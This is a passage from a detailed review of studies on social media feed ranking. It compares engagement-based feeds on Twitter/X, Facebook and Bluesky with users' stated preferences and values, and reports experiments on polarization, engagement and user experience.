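No platform could fully close that gap, because the researchers ranked posts by answers they already had, while a platform would have to predict them. Some of the 0.89 must reflect passing moods that no model could forecast. However, the small pool of posts limited how well the researchers' ranking could do. Twitter chose from well over a thousand candidates, which presumably included many good posts that never reached either top ten. The engagement feed had supplied half the pool, so it may also have contained few civil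 posts from the other side, and users who rejected the opposing posts they saw might have accepted more civil ones.

### Who took part, and when

The participants differed from typical Twitter users. Of the participants, 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of regular Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey. They also had to be willing to install a browser extension for pay on a computer rather than a phone.

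The sample's political skew matters most, because the engagement feed leaned to the right of what users followed. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data by account in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* and found that right-leaning accounts appeared in Democrats' engagement feeds about twice as often as the Democrats' follows would predict. In Republicans' feeds the excess was only 13%. The mostly left-leaning sample therefore saw unusually many posts from the other side, so the −0.18 SD for political posts could well be smaller among Twitter users as a whole. The sample included only 188 right-leaning people, too few to settle the question.

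Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous October, wrote 151 of the posts in the reverse-chronological feeds and 1,387 of the 17,300 posts in the engagement feeds, or about one in twelve. No other account's total rose by more than 144. During the study, the news outlet Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of his posts appeared because he owned the company, and users' dislike of them would be weak evidence about engagement as a proxy.

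Efstratiou and colleagues also found that accounts gained exposure if Musk had replied to them or reposted them, and if they posted more content that stirred up conflict. After controlling for these and other account characteristics, they found no further advantage for right-leaning accounts. Ranking by engagement would be expected to favor content that stirs up conflict, but the link between exposure and Musk's interactions could have several causes, including his large following. These are correlations between accounts, so they can't show how much each factor contributed to the ratings. However, the data are public, and anyone could recalculate the ratings without Musk's posts.

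The audit covered a single fortnight, so it is also weak evidence about other periods. Bouchaud and colleagues' finding of more toxic posts adds little, because it comes from the weeks just before. X has since replaced its ranking models and changed the weights. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the newer feeds of 715 American users, but it assesses them by the values that posts express rather than by a rating of each post.

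Fatigue is a smaller worry. Answering the same questions about some twenty posts is tedious, and the researchers removed the 15% or so of completed surveys that failed attention checks. The survey mixed posts from the two feeds at random, so careless answers should have affected both about equally and made the differences look smaller than they were. But fatigue could have biased the political comparison. Calling a post political brought up extra questions, so tired participants had a reason to say a post wasn't political. If they did this more readily with dull posts than with infuriating ones, the posts left in that comparison would be a biased sample.

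Participants also rated every post, whereas ordinary users scroll past most of what they see. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the first five posts of each feed instead of all ten. They found no clear difference in ratings between posts near the top of the ten and those further down. Bouchaud and colleagues' volunteers saw about 30 posts per session, so ten posts cover perhaps the first third of a session.

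### A baseline with its own history

People tend to follow accounts they come across in their feeds, so years of recommendations had already shaped the follow lists behind the reverse-chronological feed. That feed therefore doesn't show what users would have chosen without engagement ranking. People who post may also have learned to write posts that spread. If these influences made the followed accounts angrier, the +0.47 SD understates the total effect of engagement ranking on what people see. Their effect on the ratings is harder to guess, because recommendations might have led users to follow accounts they later tired of or ones they still enjoy.

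The baseline also favours accounts that post around the clock. Reuters supplied 532 posts to the reverse-chronological feeds and only 14 to the engagement feeds, and the New York Times supplied 529 and 135. The engagement feed's overall +0.06 SD looks less impressive as a result, since the baseline did nothing to limit bulk posting. For political posts, much of the comparison behind the −0.18 SD may have been between headlines from news organizations that users followed and commentary from partisans, many of whom they did not follow. Users could prefer the headlines without objecting to anger as such.

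Even on that reading, the engagement feed replaced political posts with ones that users wanted less. The reason is uncertain, so the right remedy is too. The tie-breaking rule would help if hostility was the problem, but if users mainly missed the news, a platform could get much of the benefit by showing more posts from the news accounts they already follow.

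## Audits that compare feeds with users' declared values and deliberate choices

Milli and colleagues asked people about individual posts. Other researchers have compared feeds with what people say they value in life, or with choices they make after some thought. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking tended to promote posts expressing values that users considered less important. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues found that Facebook's News Feed favoured posts by friends of the user's own race or religion, even when users were equally keen to see posts by other friends.

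### Nineteen values as a yardstick

Epstein and colleagues used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified 19 basic values that people hold in many cultures. Most people care about most of these values to some degree, so the useful information is how important each is to a person relative to the rest. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with similar ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite, and sorted them into four groups.

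In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from followed accounts, and the ranked "For You" feed. A language model fine-tuned on human ratings then scored the values that each post expressed. For each group of values, the researchers estimated whether a followed account's post was more likely to reach the For You feed if it expressed them. A positive number means that it was:

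| Group | Examples | Effect on promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | Security, tradition, obeying rules | +0.133 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty, pleasure | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, equality, tolerance | −0.054 |

They then ranked the 19 values by importance to each user and compared that ranking with two others, one based on how often the values appeared in posts from followed accounts and the other on how much X promoted them. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

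| Compared with the user's own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Between any two of the 19 values, the one that mattered more to the user was also more common among followed accounts roughly 60% of the time. X promoted that value more strongly about 45% of the time, or 42% for Democrats, which is slightly worse than chance. Users thought X leaned a little towards their values (0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats).

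In a preregistered replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats, but for Republicans the values the feed promoted had almost no relation to their own.

The estimate compares the ranked feed with all posts from accounts the user chose to follow, and it excludes posts by strangers. Ranking made the feed match Democrats' declared values slightly less well than that baseline, which is a form of proxy divergence, but the feed may still suit them fairly well. Suppose 30% of the posts from someone's followed accounts express caring, which the person values highly, and 10% express tradition, which the person doesn't. If the For You feed changes those shares to 27% and 12%, X has shifted the feed away from the person's values, but caring still appears more than twice as often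 as tradition.

Epstein and colleagues also appear to compare every user's values with the same list of values that X promoted. If so, the correlations show how well the values X promoted on average match those of different users, but can't show whether X promoted different values to different users. Some of the party gap would then arise because Democrats care less about the traditional values that X promoted to everyone.

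### Likes, reposts and replies

The extension also recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. Epstein and colleagues compared the values in the posts people reacted to with the values those people held:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted posts that expressed values they shared, but their replies had little to do with their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue. A Democrat might reply to an infuriating post, and X would then predict more replies to similar posts and show more of those posts.

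A rare action can matter a great deal to the ranking. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but the 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If X's predicted probabilities were in the same proportions as these actions, replies would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the combined score from likes, reposts and replies, depending on the mix of likes and reposts. With the weights of August 2026, the share would be between a quarter and just over two-fifths.

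The researchers observed the promoted values and the pattern of replies, but only inferred that one caused the other. They did not change the weight on replies to see whether the feed improved. Epstein stressed in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that the study was observational, and said he didn't know why the mismatch was larger for Democrats. X may have had more right-wing content, or Democrats may have been more inclined to engage with posts they disagreed with.

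The evidence on replies is also thin. The analysis of participants' own behaviour rests on 961 actions by 149 people, so a share of 6.8% would mean only about 65 replies. Replies also seem too weak an explanation for the size of the effect. A feed ranked purely by the replies in the table would have a correlation of about −0.07 for Democrats, but the actual correlation was −0.23. With so few replies, random noise may have pulled the −0.07 figure towards zero. X also trains its models on everyone's behaviour, and the posts that drew the most engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Other possible causes include actions the study didn't record, such as lingering on a post, and ranking adjustments unrelated to engagement.

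X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed part of the explanation after the paper came out. In a post that 404 Media quoted, he wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger), and that X had known people were shown more of it when they replied angrily. He said this was no longer true because a month earlier X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post," which he said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

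Bier's statement carries some weight because X can test a change on some users and compare them with others, which outside researchers usually can't do. But he was defending the product, and he didn't say how X had measured ragebait. His claim is also about angry posts, so it doesn't explain the party gap or show that the feed now fits people's values.

The published code suggests a smaller boost than fifteenfold. According to a marketing agency's reading in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a predicted reply has a weight of 5, and X adds 15 if the two users follow each other, which makes the total four times the usual weight. A friend's post with a 0.5% chance of a reply then gains as much from this term as a stranger's provocative post with a 2% chance. The change makes sense if replies to friends are mostly conversation and replies to strangers are mostly arguments.

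A little evidence suggests that feeds changed. In the LessWrong post *twitter thoughts for you*, one user reported that the share of followed accounts among the first 300 items of a For You feed rose from 27% to 37% around the time Bier announced the boost for mutual followers. According to Mick, X has since gone further. He found code that ignores predicted replies for posts labelled as fishing for replies, though he couldn't confirm that it was active. All these changes came well after Epstein and colleagues collected their data.

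### Quick reactions and deliberate choices on Facebook

Agan and colleagues looked at a different reason why engagement might mislead, which is that people often react before they think. In their model, the chance that someone clicks on a post is

P(click) = e^(u(1 − bg)) / (1 + e^(u(1 − bg)))

where u is how much the person values the post, g is 1 if it comes from someone outside their group and 0 otherwise, and b is a bias that grows when people choose quickly. For a post with u = 1, the chance of a click is 73% if the author belongs to the person's own group. For an equally valuable post by an outsider, it is 71% if b is 0.1 and 65% if b is 0.4. An algorithm that treats clicks as wants would conclude that the person cares less about outsiders' posts.

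The researchers first tested this in two online experiments. Participants chose four films from a set of 42, each recommended by a stranger whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. About half the participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock.

In the first experiment, with 981 people, participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone from their own group. For rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points, on a base of about 18%. The second experiment, with 753 white men, didn't repeat this pattern: the differences were 0.8 points with plenty of time and 0.5 when rushed, and neither was statistically significant.

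Agan and colleagues then trained recommendation algorithms on the choices. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. In the second, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the choices themselves had shown no clear bias.

An algorithm can magnify a small bias because it predicts only the average choice for each kind of film and user. If all its predictions fall between 17% and 21%, a one-point penalty can push a film far down the list. This makes the second experiment hard to interpret, because the algorithm would also magnify a chance difference in the training data. The first experiment is better evidence that haste itself increases bias.

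For the Facebook audit, 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom while research staff recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Participants rated each post that came from a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see it), and the staff noted the apparent race of its author. Among posts with the same rating, those by friends of the participant's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where the researchers studied 200 users and compared religion (Hindu or Muslim) instead of race, the difference was 1.11 places.

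That shift is small in a list of 60, but large compared with the effect of participants' ratings. In the US, own-group posts that participants rated in the lowest quarter ranked about as high as other posts rated in the next quarter up. Participants' ratings correlated with the ranking, but only weakly.

A smaller American group of 104 people also showed the staff the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. This makes it possible to compare three sets of ten posts:

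| Ten posts | Share by own-group friends |
|---|---|
| Most wanted, by the participants' ratings | 44.7% |
| First in News Feed | 50.5% |
| Most recently interacted with | 59.9% |

The feed fell between what people said they wanted and what they reacted to. The reactions partly reflect the feed, however, because people can react only to posts they see. Agan and colleagues found a gap between ranking and ratings, but without a reverse-chronological feed for comparison, they can't say whether a simpler feed would have served users better.

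### Does deliberation explain the difference?

Agan and colleagues found no such bias in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. Among 436 Americans, they could rule out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places after adjusting for how familiar each suggested person was. The estimate for Indian users was also close to zero, but the sample was so small that they couldn't rule out an advantage of up to about 0.84 places.

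The researchers attribute the contrast to people scrolling through posts quickly but thinking more about whom to befriend. A separate survey of 300 users supported this, but the average difference in deliberation was only 0.22 standard deviations. The researchers also acknowledge that the two features differ in many other ways. For example, friend suggestions may depend heavily on shared contacts, which could make their ranking less biased regardless of how carefully people choose.

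Participants might also have hidden a preference for their own race when rating posts. Agan and colleagues think this unlikely because none of the 50 participants they asked about the study's purpose mentioned race, and anyone trying to look unbiased would have had to keep a running tally over dozens of posts. They also argue that false answers should have created an apparent bias in People You May Know. That argument is weaker, because participants there rated how familiar a person was, and they had less reason to misreport that than to misreport what they wanted.

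If haste is the problem, a platform could compare people's quick actions with their slower ones. Suppose users favour their own group by 3 points in a quick reaction and by 2 points in a slower one that surveys show to be half as automatic. Extrapolating to a fully deliberate choice gives a preference of 1 point, and the platform could correct the ranking accordingly. Agan and colleagues propose a method of this kind, and a simpler one that uses a small survey to learn which types of post people click on more than they want to.

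Replies on X are a difficult case for the first method. Writing a reply takes longer than tapping "like," yet Epstein and colleagues found that likes matched people's values better than replies did. Someone can think hard about a furious reply without wanting to see more posts like the one that provoked it. A platform needs to know why people take an action as well as how quickly.

### Why race and politics point in opposite directions

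Ranking posts by users' ratings would have shown Facebook users more posts from outside their own group, but in Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit it showed users fewer posts from the other political side.

One reason is that users wanted different things. Agan and colleagues' participants rated posts by friends of other races about as highly as posts by friends of their own, whereas Twitter users often said they didn't want posts by political opponents. Many people regard racial favouritism as wrong and political favouritism as a reasonable consequence of their beliefs. Some users may also have been more candid about politics than about race.

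The posts being compared also differed in source and subject. The Facebook posts came from people the user knew or had accepted as friends, and might have nothing to do with race, as with a friend's holiday photos. On Twitter, a political opponent's post often came from an account the user had never followed, and such posts are usually about the political disagreement itself.

Ranking by engagement also moved the two feeds in opposite directions, both away from what users said they wanted. If people on Facebook mostly react to friends they feel at ease with, ranking by reactions will favour posts from their own group. On Twitter, where arguing with a stranger counts as engagement, the same method can show users more posts from the other side.

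### Ranking a feed by declared values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could choose the values in their feed directly. It ranked posts by a weighted sum, as engagement ranking does, but with values in place of actions. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values, and the user gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. If someone sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 5 − 1 = 4 points. A post that scores 6 for wealth and 0 for caring gets −3.

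In the first experiment, 141 American users saw two versions of their own X feed side by side. One kept X's order, and the other put posts expressing a particular value first. The researchers chose that value from the user's answers to a questionnaire. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of the value 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 90% of the time when the value was caring, but did no better than chance (47%) when it was respect for others, which the theory defines as avoiding upsetting or harming people.

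A second experiment let 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed only one value later picked out their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several.

Among the 47 participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the order of posts in the new feeds had almost no relation to X's order. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, meaning that two posts picked at random appeared in the same order in both feeds 53% of the time. This shows that engagement and declared values sorted these posts differently, but not that they conflicted, since ranking the posts alphabetically would probably also give a correlation near zero. X had also already selected every post, which leaves less variation in predicted engagement and would tend to lower the correlation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore go a little far in concluding that current algorithms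 don't reflect the values users want in their feeds.

The researchers also didn't ask people which feed they would rather use. People can recognize that a feed is full of caring posts without preferring it, and a single session can't show whether they would keep using it.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in the X engagement feeds they examined. Epstein and colleagues instead compared feeds with the posts of followed accounts, and found that X most strongly promoted security, tradition and obedience to rules. The two findings are compatible because if followed accounts mostly post entertainment, a feed can be full of it even when the ranking hasn't added any.

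### Holding a value and wanting to see a post

A person's values are general principles that only partly determine what the person wants to see at a given time. Among participants who could adjust all the sliders, the average correlation between their answers to the values questionnaire and their slider settings was 0.39, so their answers explained only about 15% of the variation in the settings.

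Feeds can differ from users' declared values for many ordinary reasons. Someone who cares deeply about nature may use X for football and jokes. Someone who values tolerance may want to see intolerant posts in order to challenge them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention earlier research in which some users wanted to see the misinformation their families were reading so they could discuss it with them. Their scoring system also gives a post 0 for any value the post attacks, so a post mocking environmentalists and one reporting a football score would both get 0 for connection to nature.

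This limits what the negative correlation on X can show. A Democrat may value equality above security and still want to know what Republicans are posting about crime. To find out whether that person wanted the posts, a study would have to ask about the posts themselves. Milli and colleagues did ask, and their mostly left-leaning participants preferred the political posts in the chronological feed. Their study took place about 19 months earlier and used different measures, but the two studies together make it more likely that some of the mismatch was unwelcome.

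Audits can measure what people want from a feed more accurately if they offer a wider choice of values. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) combined six lists of values, including some written for social media, and reduced them to 78 values. Unlike Schwartz's list, theirs includes qualities such as humour. In an experiment with 257 people, those who could use all 78 values described what they wanted more precisely than those who had only one of the original lists.

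Kolluri and colleagues' 78 values leave out "diversity of content," because no single post can be diverse. Yet the young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their feeds largely as a whole, including whether the posts together offered a balance of perspectives. Milli and colleagues' ratings have the same problem, since a user might want each of ten posts about the same scandal but not want all ten in a row.

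Ranking by declared values could produce echo chambers, because if a feed puts the posts that best match someone's values first, posts with other outlooks will drop out of view, whether or not the person meant to exclude them. Epstein told 404 Media that this possibility was "very scary," and his co-author Michael Bernstein told Stanford HAI that feeds shouldn't show people only what they agree with. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how much users can raise or lower a value's prevalence, or adding posts that express opposing values but still appeal to a broad range of people.

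Epstein suspects that many people would choose a varied feed even without such limits, though he says he has no data on this. If he is right, the limits would serve what users want as well as a healthier public debate. Variety would then be part of the target, and a platform would have to measure it across the whole feed instead of adding up scores for separate posts.

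## Randomized feed experiments that measured attitudes and user experience separately

In a randomized experiment, researchers change the feed for some users but not others, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the feed. An audit only compares feeds as they stand on a given day. In most of the large feed experiments, researchers set out to measure political attitudes, and their results on polarization conflict. In several, they also recorded how much people used the platform and how they felt about it, and these outcomes often did not change together. In the longest experiment, the alternative feeds slightly reduced polarization, but users also reported slightly worse experiences.

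### Why the evidence on polarization conflicts

Affective polarization is dislike of the other political side compared with one's own. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer," on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a reverse-chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

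Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its default feed after the election, while the study was running, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The default feed therefore had less misinformation than normal, which probably made the chronological feed look worse by comparison. It is less clear whether the changes affected the results on attitudes.

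In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's ranking but changed how much hostile political content users saw. The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's For You feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 10.6% of the average feed.

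For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, cutting exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment with a separate control group, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, raising exposure by 23%. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization, but they took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

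*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the For You feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to For You moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. An index of partisanship and affective polarization changed by only −0.004 SD. Switching from For You to the chronological feed had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

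The experiments changed different things, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. Computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that interventions aimed at animosity have measurable effects, while those that only adjust people's exposure to different ideologies often have little effect.

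That doesn't fully reconcile the two results from X. Piccardi and colleagues inserted enough hostile posts to raise their share from about 10.6% to 13%, an increase similar to the difference that Milli and colleagues found between Twitter's two feeds. If such a small increase cooled people's feelings by 2.5 degrees within a week, Gauthier and colleagues might have expected to see a change after seven weeks. The definitions of hostility differ, though, and people may have been more sensitive to such posts in an election summer. The confidence interval in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment also includes effects close to zero.

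Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. They infer that X's ranking probably amplifies hostile posts because it favours politics in general, but they didn't test whether ranking by engagement increases hostile content.

### Feelings during and after a session

Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys in the feed, asking people to rate their current emotions from 0 to 100. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad than the control group. Those who saw more hostile posts were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. Neither change significantly affected how calm or excited people felt. When the researchers asked at the end of the experiment about emotions over the previous week, they found no significant differences, so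 the effects were probably short-lived.

Removing hostile posts made sessions less unpleasant but didn't measurably increase positive feelings. The researchers didn't ask whether people wanted to see the posts. Someone may be glad to have read about a proposed law even if it made them furious.

The preprint reported no significant differences in time spent, likes or reposts. But ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* report that in the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that these people reacted to a slightly higher proportion of the posts they saw. A platform would therefore see a loss if it tracked total likes but a small gain if it tracked likes per post.

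Gauthier and colleagues found a clearer rise in engagement. Switching users from the chronological feed to For You raised it by 0.14 SD but had no significant effect on subjective well-being. The For You feed showed 58% fewer posts from news outlets and 21% more from entertainment accounts. Health, work and family affect people's answers about life satisfaction far more than the order of posts on X does, so the lack of a significant effect leaves open whether people preferred the feed that engaged them more.

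### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues used this to compare three feeds of their own design, in an experiment that *Nature* published in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of the feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election and surveyed them every week. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the feeds:

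- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of the major platforms
- a reverse-chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which lowered the ranking of people who post extremely often, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely

The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. If a fifth of the posts in the chronological feed had been political, the share in the engagement feed would have been about 27% before the election and 36% after it. People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, which may or may not alter their own feelings about that party.

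After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. This is direct evidence that a platform can reduce outrage and please its users more. However, only the diversified feed had this reported advantage, so the finding is not evidence that people enjoyed Bluesky less with engagement ranking than with the chronological baseline.

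The experiment ran just after Trump won the election, and Bluesky's users lean left, so many of them may have wanted a rest from political anger then but not at other times. The diversified feed also changed several things at once, so users may have liked seeing fewer posts from a few prolific accounts as much as they liked seeing less toxicity.

Oddly, the engagement feed didn't significantly increase people's posting, liking or sharing. Brady's team had far less data on each user than X or Meta has, so its feed may have been worse at finding posts that people react to. A commercial feed that optimized engagement more effectively might please users more, or it might promote even more outrage.

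### Five alternative feeds over six months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of alternatives for longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American desktop users. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in a control group that kept each platform's own ranking. The researchers chose two of the alternative feeds themselves and selected the other three through a competition.

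| Feed | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
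| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that suited the user, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Stray and colleagues had planned to combine the five feeds in their main analysis. Together, the feeds lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Part of this narrowing came from participants feeling cooler towards their own side, so the figure is not directly comparable with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, which covers only warmth towards the other side. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effects on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other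 side or support for political violence.

Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. The paper's subtitle, which describes less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement," fits the result on X better than the results on the other two platforms.

The increase in active time on X shows that X's ranking had not already maximized it. The ranking formula also counts likes, replies and other actions, so it can select posts that get reactions but don't keep people reading. However, the Diverse Approval feed significantly reduced time on X, so not every alternative feed increases it.

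The researchers measured experience by asking people whether, in the previous two weeks on each platform, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers was 0.038 standard deviations worse for people with the alternative feeds, which is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an alternative feed would be between the 48th and 49th percentiles of the control group.

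Two feeds accounted for most of the decline, Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD). The feed that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on the index. People also used these platforms on phones, where the extension didn't work, so they were recalling a mix of altered and unaltered feeds. The effects of the altered feeds alone may have been larger.

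The control group, which had the platforms' engagement-based feeds, reported slightly better experiences than people with the alternatives. This is only limited evidence in favour of engagement ranking, because Stray and colleagues chose feeds that they expected to benefit society, not feeds designed to show people what they said they wanted, and none of the five was reverse-chronological.

### Why less divisive content isn't always what users prefer

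When an algorithm removes a divisive post from a feed, another post takes its place. Suppose it replaces a friend's furious post about the closure of a local school with a measured post by a senator who disagrees with their own party. The feed is now less hostile, but the user wanted to know about the school and has never heard of the senator. The user would probably have been happier if the algorithm had replaced a stranger's insult with the friend's holiday photo.

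Stray and colleagues don't know why the two feeds did worse, but they suggest several possible reasons. Negative news can lead to negative emotions, and posts that contradict people's preconceptions can be unpleasant to read. Both feeds also showed posts from accounts that users didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they found meaningful. This displacement probably doesn't explain the decline by itself, because Diverse Approval also replaced political posts with ones from a common pool and wasn't one of the two feeds behind the decline. Its posts may have been easier to like, since it selected ones that would interest an average member of either party.

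Milli and colleagues' re-ranking showed that some users also want divisive posts. Removing such posts may serve democracy or the people they attack, but a platform can't always claim that doing so gives readers what they asked for.

The results for individual feeds show that attitudes and experience are only loosely connected. Add News reduced polarization and worsened experience. Challenging Stereotypes worsened experience without a significant effect on polarization. Promoting bridging posts while demoting toxic ones reduced polarization without a significant effect on experience. This may be because that feed only reordered posts and comments the platform had already selected for the user. The explanation is tentative because experience may have worsened even though the decline wasn't significant.

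The experience index is an imperfect measure of what people want. Someone who sees more reports of a war may be more likely to say they saw something bad for the world, and still prefer to be informed. But the index also included a question about whether people had learned something useful, on which Add News could plausibly have done well. The lower overall score for Add News suggests that any such benefit didn't make up for the drawbacks.

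### Hiding toxic posts

The clearest experimental evidence that unpleasant content can hold people's attention comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In the summer of 2022, they recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. The threshold was a score of 0.2 from an automated classifier, meaning about two in ten people would be expected to find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The mix of topics in the feeds stayed virtually the same, so the extension didn't simply remove politics.

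Hiding toxic content reduced engagement. One of the researchers wrote in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that people spent about 9% less time on Facebook and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the strongest effect on Facebook and the weakest on YouTube. People partly compensated by spending more time on other sites, such as Reddit.

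The platforms' algorithms didn't appear to adapt over the six weeks. Users whose extension hid toxic posts couldn't engage with them, but Facebook, Twitter and YouTube went on offering these users the same amount of toxic content.

Less engagement could mean that people wanted the toxic posts back, or that they no longer got drawn into arguments they would rather have avoided. To separate these possibilities, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, varying the toxicity of the posts they saw. Respondents who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click to see the comments.

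The researchers then asked how much money people would want to transcribe 100 similar posts in a future task. For example, someone might ask for $10 to transcribe polite posts and $12 to transcribe toxic ones. The extra $2 would measure how unpleasant they found the toxicity, even if they had clicked on more of the toxic posts.

Some kinds of toxic post lowered welfare on this measure, but others didn't. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, concludes from the combined evidence that toxicity can increase engagement while reducing welfare. The experiments show that extra engagement is not reliable evidence of extra value, but they don't show that toxic posts usually make people worse off.

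Transcribing is also an unusual way to encounter posts. Someone might enjoy glancing at a heated exchange but hate copying out a hundred of them word by word. Conversely, someone paid by the task may not care much what the posts say, which would hide a real dislike. Asking people whether they wanted such posts in their own feeds would have come closer to measuring what users say they want.

### The results side by side

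The table separates the outcomes of the six experiments. The changes in the second column are the ones to which the results refer.

| Experiment | Change | Engagement | Attitudes | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
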